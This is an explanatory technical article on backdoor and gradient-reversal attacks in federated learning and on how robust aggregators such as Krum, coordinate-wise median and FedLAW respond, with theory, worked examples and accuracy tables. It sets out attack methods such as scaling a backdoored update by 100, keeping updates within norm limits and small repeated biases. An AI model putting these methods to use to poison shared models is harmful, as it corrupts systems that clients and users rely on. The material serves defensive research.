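# Backdoor and inverse-gradient attacks in federated learning, and how robust aggregators respond over training rounds

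## Federated training, the two attacks and how damage is measured

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, called *clients*, such as phones, banks or hospitals. Each client trains the model on its own records and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model. The server then combines the changes from many clients into one. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the name. It focused on phones, because people's photos and messages are private and often too bulky to upload, but the same reasoning applies to hospitals that may not share patient records.

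The server never sees the clients' data, so it cannot check whether a client trained honestly, and an attacker who controls a client can send any numbers. In an *inverse-gradient attack*, the client reverses the direction of its honest contribution, which makes the whole model worse. In a *backdoor attack*, the client trains the model to misbehave only on inputs that carry a chosen mark, so ordinary tests show almost nothing wrong. Defences on the server replace the plain average of contributions with rules that discount suspicious ones. Such a rule may not discount both attackers equally fast, or catch both.

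### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. At the start of round $t$, the server sends the model's parameters $w_t$, a long list of numbers, to a group of clients. Client $k$ starts from $w_t$, makes several passes of gradient descent over its own $n_k$ examples, and ends with slightly different parameters $w_t^k$. It sends back the difference, its *update* $\Delta_t^k = w_t^k - w_t$. The server merges the updates and adds the result to $w_t$ to get the model for the next round.

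The rule for merging is the *aggregator*. The original one, federated averaging or FedAvg, gives each client a share in proportion to its data:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k p_k\,\Delta_t^k, \qquad p_k = \frac{n_k}{\sum_j n_j}, \qquad \sum_k p_k = 1.$$

The number $p_k$ is client $k$'s *aggregation weight*. Suppose one hospital holds 6,000 scans and another 2,000, so their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If the first hospital's update raises a parameter by 0.4 and the second's lowers it by 0.4, the shared model's parameter rises by 0.2.

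In a simpler variant, each client sends a single gradient, which the server subtracts from the parameters. A gradient points toward higher loss (the measure of the model's error) and an update points toward lower loss, but reversing either does the same harm.

Phones take part only occasionally, because the server picks a random fraction of them each round. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025) instead studies the "cross-silo" setting, where a moderate number of long-lived clients, such as hospitals, take part in every round. This makes client weights easier to follow over training, because each hospital has an entry for every round, while a phone may appear only once.

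FedAvg has no built-in defence, yet it remains the norm. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) list 14 federated learning platforms from industry and universities in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*. All 14 offer FedAvg, but only three list any robust aggregator among their security guarantees.

### The inverse-gradient attack

Engineers of distributed systems call a machine *Byzantine* if it may behave in any way, from sending garbage to colluding with others to send false values. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) brought the idea to gradient-based training. They assume that malicious machines have access to the aggregation rule and the honest gradients and can collude, and they prove that a single such machine can dictate the result of any weighted average with fixed weights.

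An inverse-gradient attacker computes its honest update and multiplies it by −1. For example, an attacking hospital whose honest update is +0.3 for one parameter and −0.1 for another sends −0.3 and +0.1. The attacker needs no knowledge of the other clients and no extra computing, and the false update has the same length as the true one.

The literature mostly calls this *sign-flipping*, a name that covers attacks of different strength. *RSA* (2018), an early source for the term, multiplies the honest message by a negative constant, −4 in its tests, which enlarges the message as well as reversing it. In *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020), the attacker sends the plain negative gradient. A server that checks only the length of updates may catch the fourfold version but can't catch the plain one, which is as long as the honest gradient. Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023),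 in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, flip the sign at every local training step, with 50 steps per round in their FedAvg runs, so the attacker trains to increase its own loss. The resulting update need not equal the honest update reversed, because each step starts where the last one ended.

The inverse-gradient attack harms the model without revealing private data. The similarly named *gradient inversion* is a different attack, in which someone who can see a client's update works backwards from it to the private data behind it, leaving the model unharmed. McMahan and colleagues already noted that this is easy when a model's inputs are simple word counts, because the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed.

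### The backdoor attack

Backdoors existed before they were used in federated learning. *A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) traces them to an experiment on traffic signs. An attacker added a small pixel pattern, called the *trigger*, to training images and made the model classify more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. The model behaves normally when the trigger is absent.

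Backdoor attacks moved to federated learning in 2018. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack meant to make a shared image classifier label cars with racing stripes as birds and everything else correctly. The malicious client mixed 20 such mislabelled images into each training batch of 64, so that the model learned the false rule alongside the real task. The trigger is a natural feature of the scene, so nobody has to alter the picture after training. In a keyboard model, the attack made a chosen word follow a chosen opening, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is". *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) followed within months with an attack that aimed only to misclassify a single chosen example, and the shared model still performed well on validation data.

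The timing of backdoor attacks varies a great deal. *CRFL* (2021) considers an attack in which the malicious clients all attack in one round and train honestly before and after it, while the backdoor remains in the model. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) regards such one-off attacks as less realistic than a backdoor that clients build up over many rounds, though a lone attacker's backdoor may fade as honest training overwrites it. A defence that lowers clients' weights gradually has difficulty with a one-off attack, because by the time a malicious client's weight has dropped, the client is sending honest updates again.

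### Poisoning the data or altering the update

An attacker can corrupt a client's training data or the update it sends. *Label flipping* is a form of data poisoning that changes only the labels. In Li and colleagues' version, with ten classes numbered 0 to 9, every 0 becomes a 9, every 1 becomes an 8 and so on, and the client then trains normally on the false labels. The attacker needs access only to the data, so someone who cannot modify the training software can still use this attack. The inverse-gradient attack alters the update instead of the data.

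A backdoor attacker can train on triggered examples and submit the resulting update unchanged, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that averaging cancels most of the backdoor and the shared model soon loses the rest. Their remedy, *model replacement*, multiplies the backdoored update, by 100 in their experiments, so that it survives the average. On the image task, an attacker using this method with 1% of the clients did as well as a data poisoner with 20%. Scaling makes the update very large, which a server that inspects individual updates could notice, so they also added a penalty for abnormality to the attacker's training. Backdoor results are hard to compare without knowing which version the attacker used.

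### Two measures of damage

*Main-task accuracy* is the share of test inputs without a trigger that the model classifies correctly. It is a good indicator of the inverse-gradient attack. When Li and colleagues had 5 of 20 clients flip signs under FedAvg, with the data spread evenly, accuracy on the ten-class image set CIFAR-10 fell from 80.19% to 10.00%, the level of random guessing.

Main-task accuracy is close to useless for measuring a backdoor. CIFAR-10 has 21 images of cars with racing stripes among tens of thousands of images, so a model that misclassified all of them would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that the backdoor worked almost 100% of the time immediately after a single malicious update, with no effect on main-task accuracy.

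Researchers therefore report a second number, the *attack success rate*, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel (2020), in *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate*, measure it by taking all the test images of one class, say sandals, stamping a small plus sign on each, and counting how many the model classifies as sneakers. They also track accuracy on unstamped sandals, which would fall if the backdoor affected the whole class.

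The backdoor success rate needs careful interpretation. A clean model does not always score zero. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues stamped a pattern on images of every kind and counted "bird" answers, a failed backdoor still scored 10% because a tenth of the images were birds. Their figures for striped cars and similar triggers come from 1,000 rotated and cropped copies of three photographs. Success also decays after a one-off attack, so measuring it only at the end of training can miss a backdoor that worked for many rounds. The server cannot compute the rate at all because it does not know the trigger.

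### The standard robust aggregators

Robust aggregators try to limit what a minority of bad updates can do. Six recur throughout the literature.

- **Krum**, from Blanchard and colleagues, scores each update by its squared distances to its nearest neighbours and keeps only the update with the lowest score. With $n$ clients, up to $f$ of them malicious, it counts $n-f-2$ neighbours, and its guarantee requires $2f+2<n$.
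- **Coordinate-wise median** takes each parameter separately and uses the middle value among the clients.
- **Trimmed mean** also works parameter by parameter: it drops a set fraction of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest.
- **Bulyan** uses Krum to select a group of mutually consistent updates, then refines them with a median.
- **Geometric median**, the basis of the method RFA (robust federated aggregation), finds the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.
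- **Centred clipping** starts from the previous round's combined update, pulls in any client's update that lies further away than a set radius, and averages the results.

A small case shows how differently they behave. González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025), in *ByzFL*, a software library for testing such defences, take three honest clients with updates (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9). Let a fourth client send the honest average reversed, (−4, −5, −6). Working through the definitions gives:

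| Aggregator | Combined update |
|---|---|
| Honest clients only, averaged | (4, 5, 6) |
| Plain average of all four | (2, 2.5, 3) |
| Trimmed mean, one value off each end | (2.5, 3.5, 4.5) |
| Coordinate-wise median | (2.5, 3.5, 4.5) |
| Krum | (1, 2, 3) |
| Geometric median | (4, 5, 6) |

Krum rejects the attacker, but its result is further from the honest average than the undefended mean because it also discards two of the three honest updates. Those three updates tie, so Krum picks the one from the lowest-numbered client. Four clients are also too few for Krum's guarantee to apply. The geometric median's perfect score is luck, because one honest client's update happened to lie exactly in the middle.

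Only some of these rules give each client a single weight per round. Krum gives the chosen client a weight of one and every other client zero. The geometric median is equivalent to a weighted average in which clients further from the result get less weight. Centred clipping shrinks each client's deviation by a single factor, which can be treated roughly as a weight. Coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean provide no such number, because they may use a client's value for one parameter and discard it for another. Bulyan's selection stage shows which clients were included, but its median stage works coordinate by coordinate.

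### When honest clients disagree

All these rules treat an update as suspicious if it is far from most of the others. That works if honest clients send similar updates, which they do when their datasets are random draws from one pool (independent and identically distributed, or IID). Real clients usually hold *heterogeneous* (non-IID) data, with different mixes of labels or different kinds of input.

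Suppose two hospitals train a model to detect pneumonia, each with 1,000 chest scans. Pneumonia appears in 900 scans at hospital A, a specialist clinic, and in 100 at hospital B, which screens healthy people. The model initially gives every scan a 50% chance of pneumonia. One of its parameters is a baseline that raises or lowers that chance for all scans alike. In a standard logistic model, the honest push on this parameter is the average of truth minus prediction, which is 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 for A and 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 for B. Although both hospitals are honest, B's push on this parameter is exactly A's with the sign flipped.

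A rule that excludes B also excludes most of the healthy scans, which biases the model towards predicting pneumonia. Such exclusion can reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks. In Li and colleagues' FedAvg runs on CIFAR-10 with no malicious clients, moving from IID to strongly heterogeneous data cut the plain average's accuracy from 80.19% to 63.35%, and Krum's from 72.04% to 27.09%. Parsa and colleagues note that removing suspected attackers and then weighting the remaining clients equally can leave some labels underrepresented, so their aggregator, FedLAW, learns the weights together with the model.

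## Theory: how each attack moves the model and what robust aggregation guarantees

Plain averaging minimises a different function under each attack, which explains much of how the attacks behave over many rounds. Suppose every client holds the same amount of data and sends one gradient per round. Let $f$ be the fraction of clients that are malicious (in Krum's formula, it was a count).

### What averaging minimises

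Write $F_H$ for the honest clients' average loss and $F_M$ for the malicious clients' average loss on their own, unaltered data. In an inverse-gradient attack the malicious clients send $-\nabla F_M$. With step size $\alpha$, the server therefore computes

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha\left[(1-f)\nabla F_H - f\,\nabla F_M\right],$$

which is ordinary gradient descent on

$$J_{\text{reversed}} = (1-f)F_H - f F_M.$$

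The server lowers the loss on the honest clients' data and raises it on the attackers' data. In a backdoor attack the malicious clients send the true gradient of a different loss, $F_P$, measured on a mix of clean and poisoned examples. The server then descends on

$$J_{\text{backdoor}} = (1-f)F_H + f F_P.$$

If clients take several local steps per round, their updates only approximate gradients, and these two formulas become approximations as well.

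The sign in front of the second term matters because classifiers normally use cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. This loss is never negative and has no upper limit. For example, it is 4.6 at $p = 0.01$ and 9.2 at $p = 0.0001$. $J_{\text{backdoor}}$ therefore cannot fall below zero, but $J_{\text{reversed}}$ can fall without limit, provided the model can keep increasing its loss on the attackers' examples without increasing its loss on the honest clients' examples as much.

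The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the model's score for an answer is the predicted probability minus the true value, which is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for any other. The gradient fades to zero on examples the model has learned, but its size stays close to the maximum of 1 on examples the model gets confidently wrong. Honest clients' updates therefore shrink as training succeeds, while the reversed updates stay large and nothing slows the attack down.

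The backdoor objective contains much less conflict. A stamped image and its unstamped original are different inputs, so a network with spare capacity can give the right answer to the original and the attacker's answer to the stamped image. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) defines the attacker's aim as high accuracy on ordinary data and backdoor examples together, and proves a condition under which the attacker can have both in full. Suppose that slightly altered versions of the backdoor inputs already fool the model, and that one layer's responses to all the examples, clean and backdoor, are linearly independent. Then some change to that layer's weights gives every backdoor example the attacker's answer and leaves the output on every clean example unchanged. Few networks meet this condition for a whole training set, because the layer needs at least as many units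 as there are examples, but the result shows why spare capacity helps the attacker.

How much conflict remains depends on the labels the attacker chooses. In Parsa and colleagues' version, the attacker puts an 8 × 8-pixel black square in the middle of each image and gives the image a random label. If each image gets its own random draw, no rule connects the square to a label. The best the model can then do on new images is to give all ten classes equal probability, for a loss of about 2.3. An attacker with one fixed target label can drive its loss close to zero, which should make the attacker harder to spot.

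A server can detect a client that reverses its gradient only from the gradient's direction, because the client's data is clean and its reported loss looks normal. Parsa and colleagues point out that poisoned data both raises the reported loss and changes the gradient's direction, and FedLAW's weight update uses both signals. But their argument about poisoned data assumes a model trained on clean data. Once the shared model has learned a consistent backdoor, the loss on the poisoned data falls, its gradient shrinks, and the attacker starts to resemble an honest client.

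### Identical clients, and clients that differ

If all clients have the same data, honest clients send $g$ and attackers send $-g$. The average is

$$(1-f)g - fg = (1-2f)\,g.$$

With 40% attackers, the model still moves in the right direction but at a fifth of the speed. A minority that only reverses its gradients can't turn training round. If the attackers also multiply their gradients by $c$, the average becomes $(1-f-fc)\,g$, which points the wrong way once

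$$c > \frac{1-f}{f}.$$

The threshold is 9 for 10% attackers, 4 for 20% and 1.5 for 40%. The fourfold amplification in the RSA experiments therefore stops training at exactly 20% attackers and reverses it above that.

A server can block amplification by shortening any update that exceeds a set length. Parsa and colleagues assume such a limit in their theory, with no malicious gradient longer than the longest honest one. When clients are identical, this limit keeps $c$ at about 1, so a minority that reverses its gradients can only delay training.

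Once the clients' data differ, a small minority can do far worse damage. Take the scheme that Parsa and colleagues use for ten-class data such as MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They divide 200 clients into ten groups, one per digit. A share $q$ of each digit's images goes to its own group, and the other nine groups divide the rest. Suppose the attackers are the whole of the "seven" group, 10% of all clients. They hold a share $q$ of the sevens, so in $J_{\text{reversed}}$ the sevens carry a net weight of

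$$(1-q) - q = 1 - 2q$$

relative to training without an attack. This is −0.2 at $q = 0.6$ and −0.8 at $q = 0.9$. Every other digit keeps a weight above 0.9. Had the data been spread evenly, the same attackers would have left all ten digits with a weight of 0.8.

So FedAvg unlearns the sevens even though 90% of the clients are honest. One negative weight is enough to remove the lower bound, as long as the model can tell sevens from other digits. The push is four times as strong at $q = 0.9$ as at $q = 0.6$, which is consistent with Parsa and colleagues' finding that undefended FedAvg collapses at a smaller share of attackers when the data are more skewed. They chose attackers by group. When they chose them at random instead, FedAvg lost much less accuracy, because every group kept enough honest clients to outweigh the attackers.

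### Ten clients, four of them malicious

A small example shows what a robust rule adds. Each update has two coordinates, the first for the main task and the second for the backdoor. Six honest clients all send (1, 0), and four attackers send either the reversed update (−1, 0) or a backdoor update (1, 1).

Now let the honest clients differ in the second coordinate, with values −1, −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. Their average is still (1, 0).

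| Honest clients | Attack | Mean | Coordinate-wise median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All send (1, 0) | Reversed, (−1, 0) | (0.2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| All send (1, 0) | Backdoor, (1, 1) | (1, 0.4) | (1, 0) |
| Differ in second coordinate | Reversed, (−1, 0) | (0.2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Differ in second coordinate | Backdoor, (1, 1) | (1, 0.4) | (1, 0.8) |

When honest clients agree, the median removes both attacks completely. When they differ, it still removes the reversal, because all six honest clients agree on the first coordinate and outnumber the four attackers. Against the backdoor, however, it does worse than no defence. The second coordinates in order are −1, −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and then five 1s, so the median is 0.8, while the plain average is 0.4. Attackers can shift the median without a majority on any coordinate where the honest clients are split.

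One honest client sends (1, 1), exactly what the attackers send. No rule that looks only at this round's updates can separate them. Krum does worse still. The five identical copies of (1, 1) are one another's nearest neighbours and all score zero, so Krum adopts the backdoor update whole. (With four attackers among ten clients, Krum's formal guarantee just fails to apply.)

Honest clients that resemble an attacker also occur in practice. Wang and colleagues ran a backdoor attack meant to make the model classify Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, and gave ten honest clients some of the same pictures with correct labels. Krum never selected an update from the attacker or from any of these ten clients.

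### What a robust aggregator guarantees

The usual guarantee is that the combined update stays near the average of the honest ones. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, put it in a compact form. Let $\bar{x}$ be the honest average, $\hat{x}$ the aggregator's output, and $\rho^2$ a limit on the expected squared distance between any two honest updates. They call a rule robust if

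$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{x} - \bar{x}\|^2 \le c\,f\rho^2$$

for some constant $c$ and for every attacker share $f$ up to a breakdown point, which can't exceed one half. With no attackers, or with identical honest updates, the rule must return the honest average exactly. Otherwise the permitted error grows with the number of attackers and with the disagreement among honest clients.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that no aggregation rule can avoid that growth, since every rule has an error of at least order $f\rho^2$. They compare two situations. In one, every client is honest, and a client occasionally sends a large but genuine value. In the other, every honest client sends zero and the attackers send the large values. The server may receive the same set of numbers in both cases, but the right answers differ, so any rule errs in at least one of them.

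Several well-known aggregators do not meet the definition. Suppose an odd number of honest clients each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true average is 0, but the median and Krum always return +1 or −1, however many clients there are and even with no attacker present. Centred clipping meets the definition. The proof covers at most 10% attackers and gives $c = 4000$, a constant that Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to improve. The result shows how the error scales but gives little indication of how large it will be in a given system.

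An older definition, from Blanchard and colleagues' work on Krum, concerns direction. If $g$ is the true gradient and $F$ the aggregator's output, they require

$$\langle \mathbb{E}F,\, g\rangle \ge (1-\sin\zeta)\,\|g\|^2 > 0$$

for some angle $\zeta$ below 90°, along with limits on how large $F$ can get. On average, then, the server must move at least partly downhill on the honest loss.

FedLAW's guarantee, which Parsa and colleagues call Theorem 2, combines closeness and direction. With $n$ clients, up to $b$ of them malicious and $2b+2 \le n$, it puts a limit $\eta$ on the distance between the expected aggregate and the honest mean gradient $g$. If $\eta$ is smaller than the length of $g$, the angle between the two has a sine of at most $\eta/\|g\|$. The result holds with high probability rather than with certainty, because clients compute gradients on random batches. Five quantities feed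 into $\eta$:

- **Differences in loss** between honest clients. The formula divides these by the step size, so at the step size of 0.01 used in the experiments they count a hundredfold. Parsa and colleagues measured them under severe attack and skewed data and found them very small.
- **Differences in gradient direction** between honest clients, written $H$.
- **Differences in gradient length** between honest clients.
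- **Variance from each client's finite dataset**, multiplied by the number of model parameters.
- **Noise from random batches**, which shrinks as the batches grow.

Only the batch noise is under the engineers' control. The differences in loss, direction and length come from the clients' data, and larger batches do nothing to reduce them. Dropping everything except $H$ from the formula leaves a floor under the bound:

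$$\eta \ \ge\ \left(2\sqrt{b} + \frac{2b}{\sqrt{n-b}}\right)H.$$

In the ten-client example, $H$ is about 0.68, so $\eta$ is at least 5. The honest mean has length 1, so the theorem does not restrict the direction. In Parsa and colleagues' harshest experiments, which have 80 attackers among 200 clients, the bracket is about 32. The theorem then restricts the direction only if the honest gradients differ by roughly 3% of their mean length or less, which is unlikely for data with $q = 0.9$.

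The bound depends on the number of attackers as well as their share. Doubling the number of both honest clients and attackers loosens it by a factor of about 1.4, but leaves Karimireddy and colleagues' limit unchanged. FedLAW may perform far better in practice than its theorem guarantees, but the theorem wouldn't explain the better performance.

Engineers can also try to make honest updates more alike before aggregating them, which reduces $\rho$. González and colleagues include several such steps in their library, among them bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing.

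### Whether closeness rules out a backdoor

The median's result in the last row of the table, (1, 0.8), has a squared distance of 0.64 from the honest mean. For these honest clients, $\rho^2$ is 1.12 and $f\rho^2$ is about 0.45, so a rule with $c = 1.43$ could return this update and still count as robust. The proved constant for centred clipping is thousands of times larger than that.

The directional guarantee does not rule out a backdoor either. The inner product of (1, 0.8) with the honest mean (1, 0) is 1, the same as without an attack. The attackers' own update, (1, 1), also scores 1, while the reversed update scores −1 and fails. A rule that meets this condition therefore stops reversal from winning, but the condition does not limit movement perpendicular to the honest gradient, where a well-made backdoor mostly lies.

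A limit on update length won't exclude the backdoor either. In the example, the attackers' updates are exactly as long as the longest honest one, so they satisfy the assumption behind FedLAW's theorem. Wang and colleagues describe an attacker that ensures its update stays within the server's limit by repeatedly pulling its model, during local training, back into a ball around the shared model whose radius is below that limit.

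Closeness rules out the backdoor when honest updates are identical, because $\rho$ is then zero and a robust aggregator returns their average with no malicious component. The protection weakens as soon as honest clients differ, and attackers can choose the direction of the permitted error.

Guarantees about the final model leave a similar gap. Parsa and colleagues prove that FedLAW converges to a neighbourhood of a good solution, with a radius set by the aggregator's remaining bias and variance. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang and colleagues show that a backdoored model can lie inside such a neighbourhood. Under their independence condition, the change needed in one layer is at most

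$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{m}}{s},$$

where $m$ is the number of backdoor examples, $s$ measures how distinct the layer's responses to the examples are, and $\varepsilon$ is the size of an *adversarial* perturbation, a small change to an input that makes the unaltered model answer wrongly. Ordinary image classifiers are notoriously open to such perturbations. A model that tiny input changes can fool may thus have a backdoored twin close by.

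González and colleagues' library contains tuned attacks that search for the strength that moves the aggregate furthest from the honest mean. These are a sensible test of a defence against sabotage. However, a backdoor attacker wants to keep that distance small, so a defence could pass all these tests and still let the backdoor in.

### Flat directions

A backdoor can succeed when honest clients push a coordinate in different directions, as in the example, but also when their gradients are close to zero. *Invariant Aggregator for Defending against Federated Backdoor Attacks* (Wang, Koyejo and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that well-designed neural networks have *flat* regions around their minima. In these regions, the honest loss barely changes along some directions in parameter space, and the honest gradient along those directions is no larger than some small number $\gamma$.

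Attackers need only a small push to move the model along a direction where the honest loss is nearly flat. If eight honest clients send (1, −0.01) and two attackers send (1, 0.05), the mean of the second coordinate is +0.002. The model therefore moves in the attackers' direction, although their updates point less than four degrees away from the honest ones. In general, if the honest updates have an opposing component of size $\gamma$, attackers with a share $f$ of the data need a component just over $\gamma(1-f)/f$, which is $4\gamma$ here. When the honest loss is flatter, the push can be smaller and is harder to detect. The attackers can also copy honest behaviour in all other coordinates with little effect on the backdoor.

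An attacker can make the loss flatter by choosing trigger inputs that honest clients are unlikely to have. If honest clients hold similar inputs with correct labels, their loss rises as the model learns the backdoor, and their gradients counteract it. The *edge-case* attacks in *Attack of the Tails* avoid this by using rare inputs.

Comparing whole updates is a poor defence in this situation. FLTrust, for example, computes a reference gradient on a small trusted dataset and weights each client by the cosine similarity between its update and the reference. Wang and colleagues analyse a case with two coordinates, one honest client and one attacker. If the honest gradient's component along the flat coordinate is less than about 31% of its length, the attacker can agree with the reference on the other coordinate, keep a good score, and still determine the sign of the flat one.

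A minority of attackers can flip the sign of the coordinate-wise median on flat coordinates, where the honest gradient is so small that noise splits the honest clients on its sign. Without noise, if eight honest clients send −0.01 and two attackers send positive values, the median is −0.01. Now suppose random batches add an error with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each honest value. Each honest client then has a 42% chance of sending a positive value. If at least four of them do, which happens about 45% of the time, at least six of the ten values are positive and so is the median. With an honest gradient of −0.1 and the same noise, that chance falls below 1 in 50,000.

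Wang and colleagues' aggregator measures how strongly clients agree on each coordinate's sign. It averages the clients' signs and sets the coordinate to zero unless the average exceeds a threshold $\tau$ in absolute value. For each remaining coordinate, it takes a trimmed mean of the clients' values, so that a few huge values can't skew the result. Wang and colleagues prove that this makes a step towards the attackers' solution less likely than using a trimmed mean alone.

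The proof assumes that, on the coordinate in question, every honest client's update has the opposite sign to the attackers'. This assumption fails in the ten-client example, where three honest clients' updates share the attackers' sign. The two attacks also place opposite limits on the threshold $\tau$. Where honest clients are evenly split, backdoor attackers who make up a fraction $f$ of clients produce a sign agreement of $f$, so the server needs $\tau \ge f$ to block them. Where honest clients are unanimous, reversing attackers reduce the agreement to $1-2f$, so the server needs $\tau < 1-2f$ or training stops. A threshold can meet both conditions only if $f$ is below one third. With 20% attackers, any threshold from 0.2 to just below 0.6 works. With 40%, none does, and a server that blocks the backdoor also lets reversing attackers block updates to every parameter.

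### Looking for the backdoor in the model

If the aggregator can't keep a backdoor out, the server might try to find it in the finished model. *Attack of the Tails* contains two results suggesting that this is difficult. In one, Wang and colleagues prove that even a defender who has both the trained network and a function that gives the correct label for every input faces an NP-hard problem in deciding whether the two ever disagree. This means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows.

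The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in which one must decide whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula built from clauses of three terms each. It converts any such formula into a network that misclassifies some input exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast, fully reliable backdoor checker would therefore solve 3-SAT as well.

Their second result concerns search by gradients, the usual way to hunt for suspicious inputs. They construct two functions that agree everywhere except in a tiny region. Outside it the difference between them is flat, so gradients give no hint of where to look. For instance, let them differ only where the average of $n$ inputs, each between 0 and 1, exceeds three quarters. A random input lands there with probability at most $e^{-n/8}$, about $10^{-43}$ for an image of 784 pixels. (The proof sketch in the paper puts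 the cut-off at one half, which half of all inputs exceed, but the argument works with the higher value.)

These worst-case results rule out a general test that can certify any network as free of backdoors with a reasonable amount of computation. A federated learning server is worse off than the defender they assume, because it has no perfect source of labels. However, the results don't show that the backdoors people actually plant are hard to find. A trigger such as a black square in the middle of the picture is far easier to guess than a solution to a logic puzzle. The results also don't cover a server that checks updates as they arrive instead of inspecting the model afterwards.

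### Small biases repeated over many rounds

All the guarantees so far limit the damage in a single round, but training takes hundreds of rounds. Attackers can add the same bias in every round, keeping it small enough to pass for ordinary noise. In the *A Little Is Enough* attack, malicious clients estimate the mean and standard deviation of the updates for each parameter and send the mean plus a small multiple of the standard deviation. The bias adds up over time because, unlike honest noise, it doesn't cancel out.

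Karimireddy and colleagues prove that every aggregation rule without memory is vulnerable to attacks of this kind. Their result covers any method whose output stays the same when the clients' names are shuffled within each round. This includes Krum, Bulyan, the medians and trimmed mean, which combine each round's updates without using earlier rounds or the clients' identities.

The proof again uses two problems that look alike. Suppose 24% of clients may be malicious and the model has a single parameter $x$.

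1. In one problem everybody is honest. A client's gradient is usually $x$, but with probability 4% it is $x - 5$. The average gradient is $x - 0.2$, so the best value of $x$ is 0.2.
2. In the other, every honest client always sends $x$, so the best value is 0. Each round, some malicious clients send $x - 5$, as many as would have done so by chance in the first problem.

With probability at least one half, there are enough attackers to keep up this imitation in every round. For 100 rounds, the proof needs about 94 clients. The server then receives the same collection of numbers in both problems in every round. A memoryless rule therefore ends at the same $x$ in both and must be wrong in at least one, and more rounds do not help. For a loss with curvature $\mu$ and gradient noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the remaining error is on the order of $f\sigma^2/\mu$.

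A server can tell the two problems apart by keeping a record for each client. The unusual values come from different clients each time in the all-honest problem but always from the same 24% in the other, so the server will see the difference within a few rounds.

Karimireddy and colleagues' own remedy places the memory with the clients. Each one sends a running average of its gradients, called *momentum*:

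$$m_t = (1-\beta)\,g_t + \beta\,m_{t-1}.$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, this averages over roughly the last ten rounds and cuts the variance of honest updates to about a tenth. A constant malicious bias doesn't shrink, so it stands out against the reduced noise, and any aggregator that meets their definition can limit it. They prove that the error then goes to zero as training continues. FedLAW also carries information between rounds, but in a different way: it adjusts each client's weight from its value in the previous round. Theorem 2, however, applies to each round separately.

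This result does not solve the problem of backdoors. The proof assumes that all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution, so any lasting difference between clients must be malicious. But a hospital with unusual patients also differs from the rest in the same way every round, and averaging over time makes its difference stand out just as an attacker's does. Karimireddy and colleagues treat backdoors as a separate problem from the attacks they analyse, and as an open one when clients' data differ.

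Memory also helps only if the attackers stay the same. If a different set of clients can be malicious in each round, a client's past behavior doesn't indicate whether it is malicious now, and Karimireddy and colleagues note that their impossibility result then applies to every algorithm, including those with memory.

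## Experiments on the finished model: accuracy and backdoor success

In theory, a server has to remove almost all of a gradient-reversing client's influence to protect the model, and a backdoor can get past aggregation rules that stop gradient reversal. Researchers usually check these predictions by training a model to the end under attack and then testing the finished model.

### Accuracy under both attacks

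Parsa and colleagues ran both attacks against FedLAW and eleven other aggregators under the same conditions. They divided each dataset among 200 clients, all of which took part in every round. The clients trained a small fully connected network for 200 rounds on MNIST, and a four-layer convolutional network for 400 rounds on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes. Each label had a group of clients that held a fraction $q$ of its images, with $q$ set to 0.6 or 0.9. Between 10% and 40% of the clients were malicious. Each reported number is the mean of five runs.

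Parsa and colleagues fill one label group with attackers before starting on the next, so at 40% the 80 attackers take up four whole groups. At $q = 0.9$ these attackers hold 14/15 of the images of four classes. Even with a perfect defence, the model would have to learn those classes from the 1/15 held by honest clients. This probably explains why FedLAW's accuracy under the backdoor attack falls from 66.53% with 10% attackers to 59.90% with 40%.

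Test accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 at $q = 0.9$ with 40% malicious clients was as follows. Guessing would give 10%.

| Aggregator | Inverse gradient | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg (no defence) | 10.00 | 55.94 |
| Centred clipping | 10.00 | 56.54 |
| RFA | 10.00 | 59.04 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 34.10 | 52.14 |
| Trimmed mean | 38.17 | 52.92 |
| Krum | 17.03 | 10.06 |
| Bulyan | 56.24 | 18.62 |
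| FedLAW | 59.38 | 59.90 |

Bulyan ranks second under the inverse-gradient attack and second to last under the backdoor. RFA and FedAvg rank low under the first and high under the second. The same reversal appears on MNIST, where Bulyan reaches 83.80% accuracy under the inverse-gradient attack but 33.89% under the backdoor, while FedAvg reaches 10.00% and 79.74%. On CIFAR-100, Bulyan fails against both attacks, with 2.61% accuracy under the inverse-gradient attack and 1.00% under the backdoor. The corresponding figures are 1.00% and 24.35% for FedAvg, and 18.42% and 26.37% for FedLAW.

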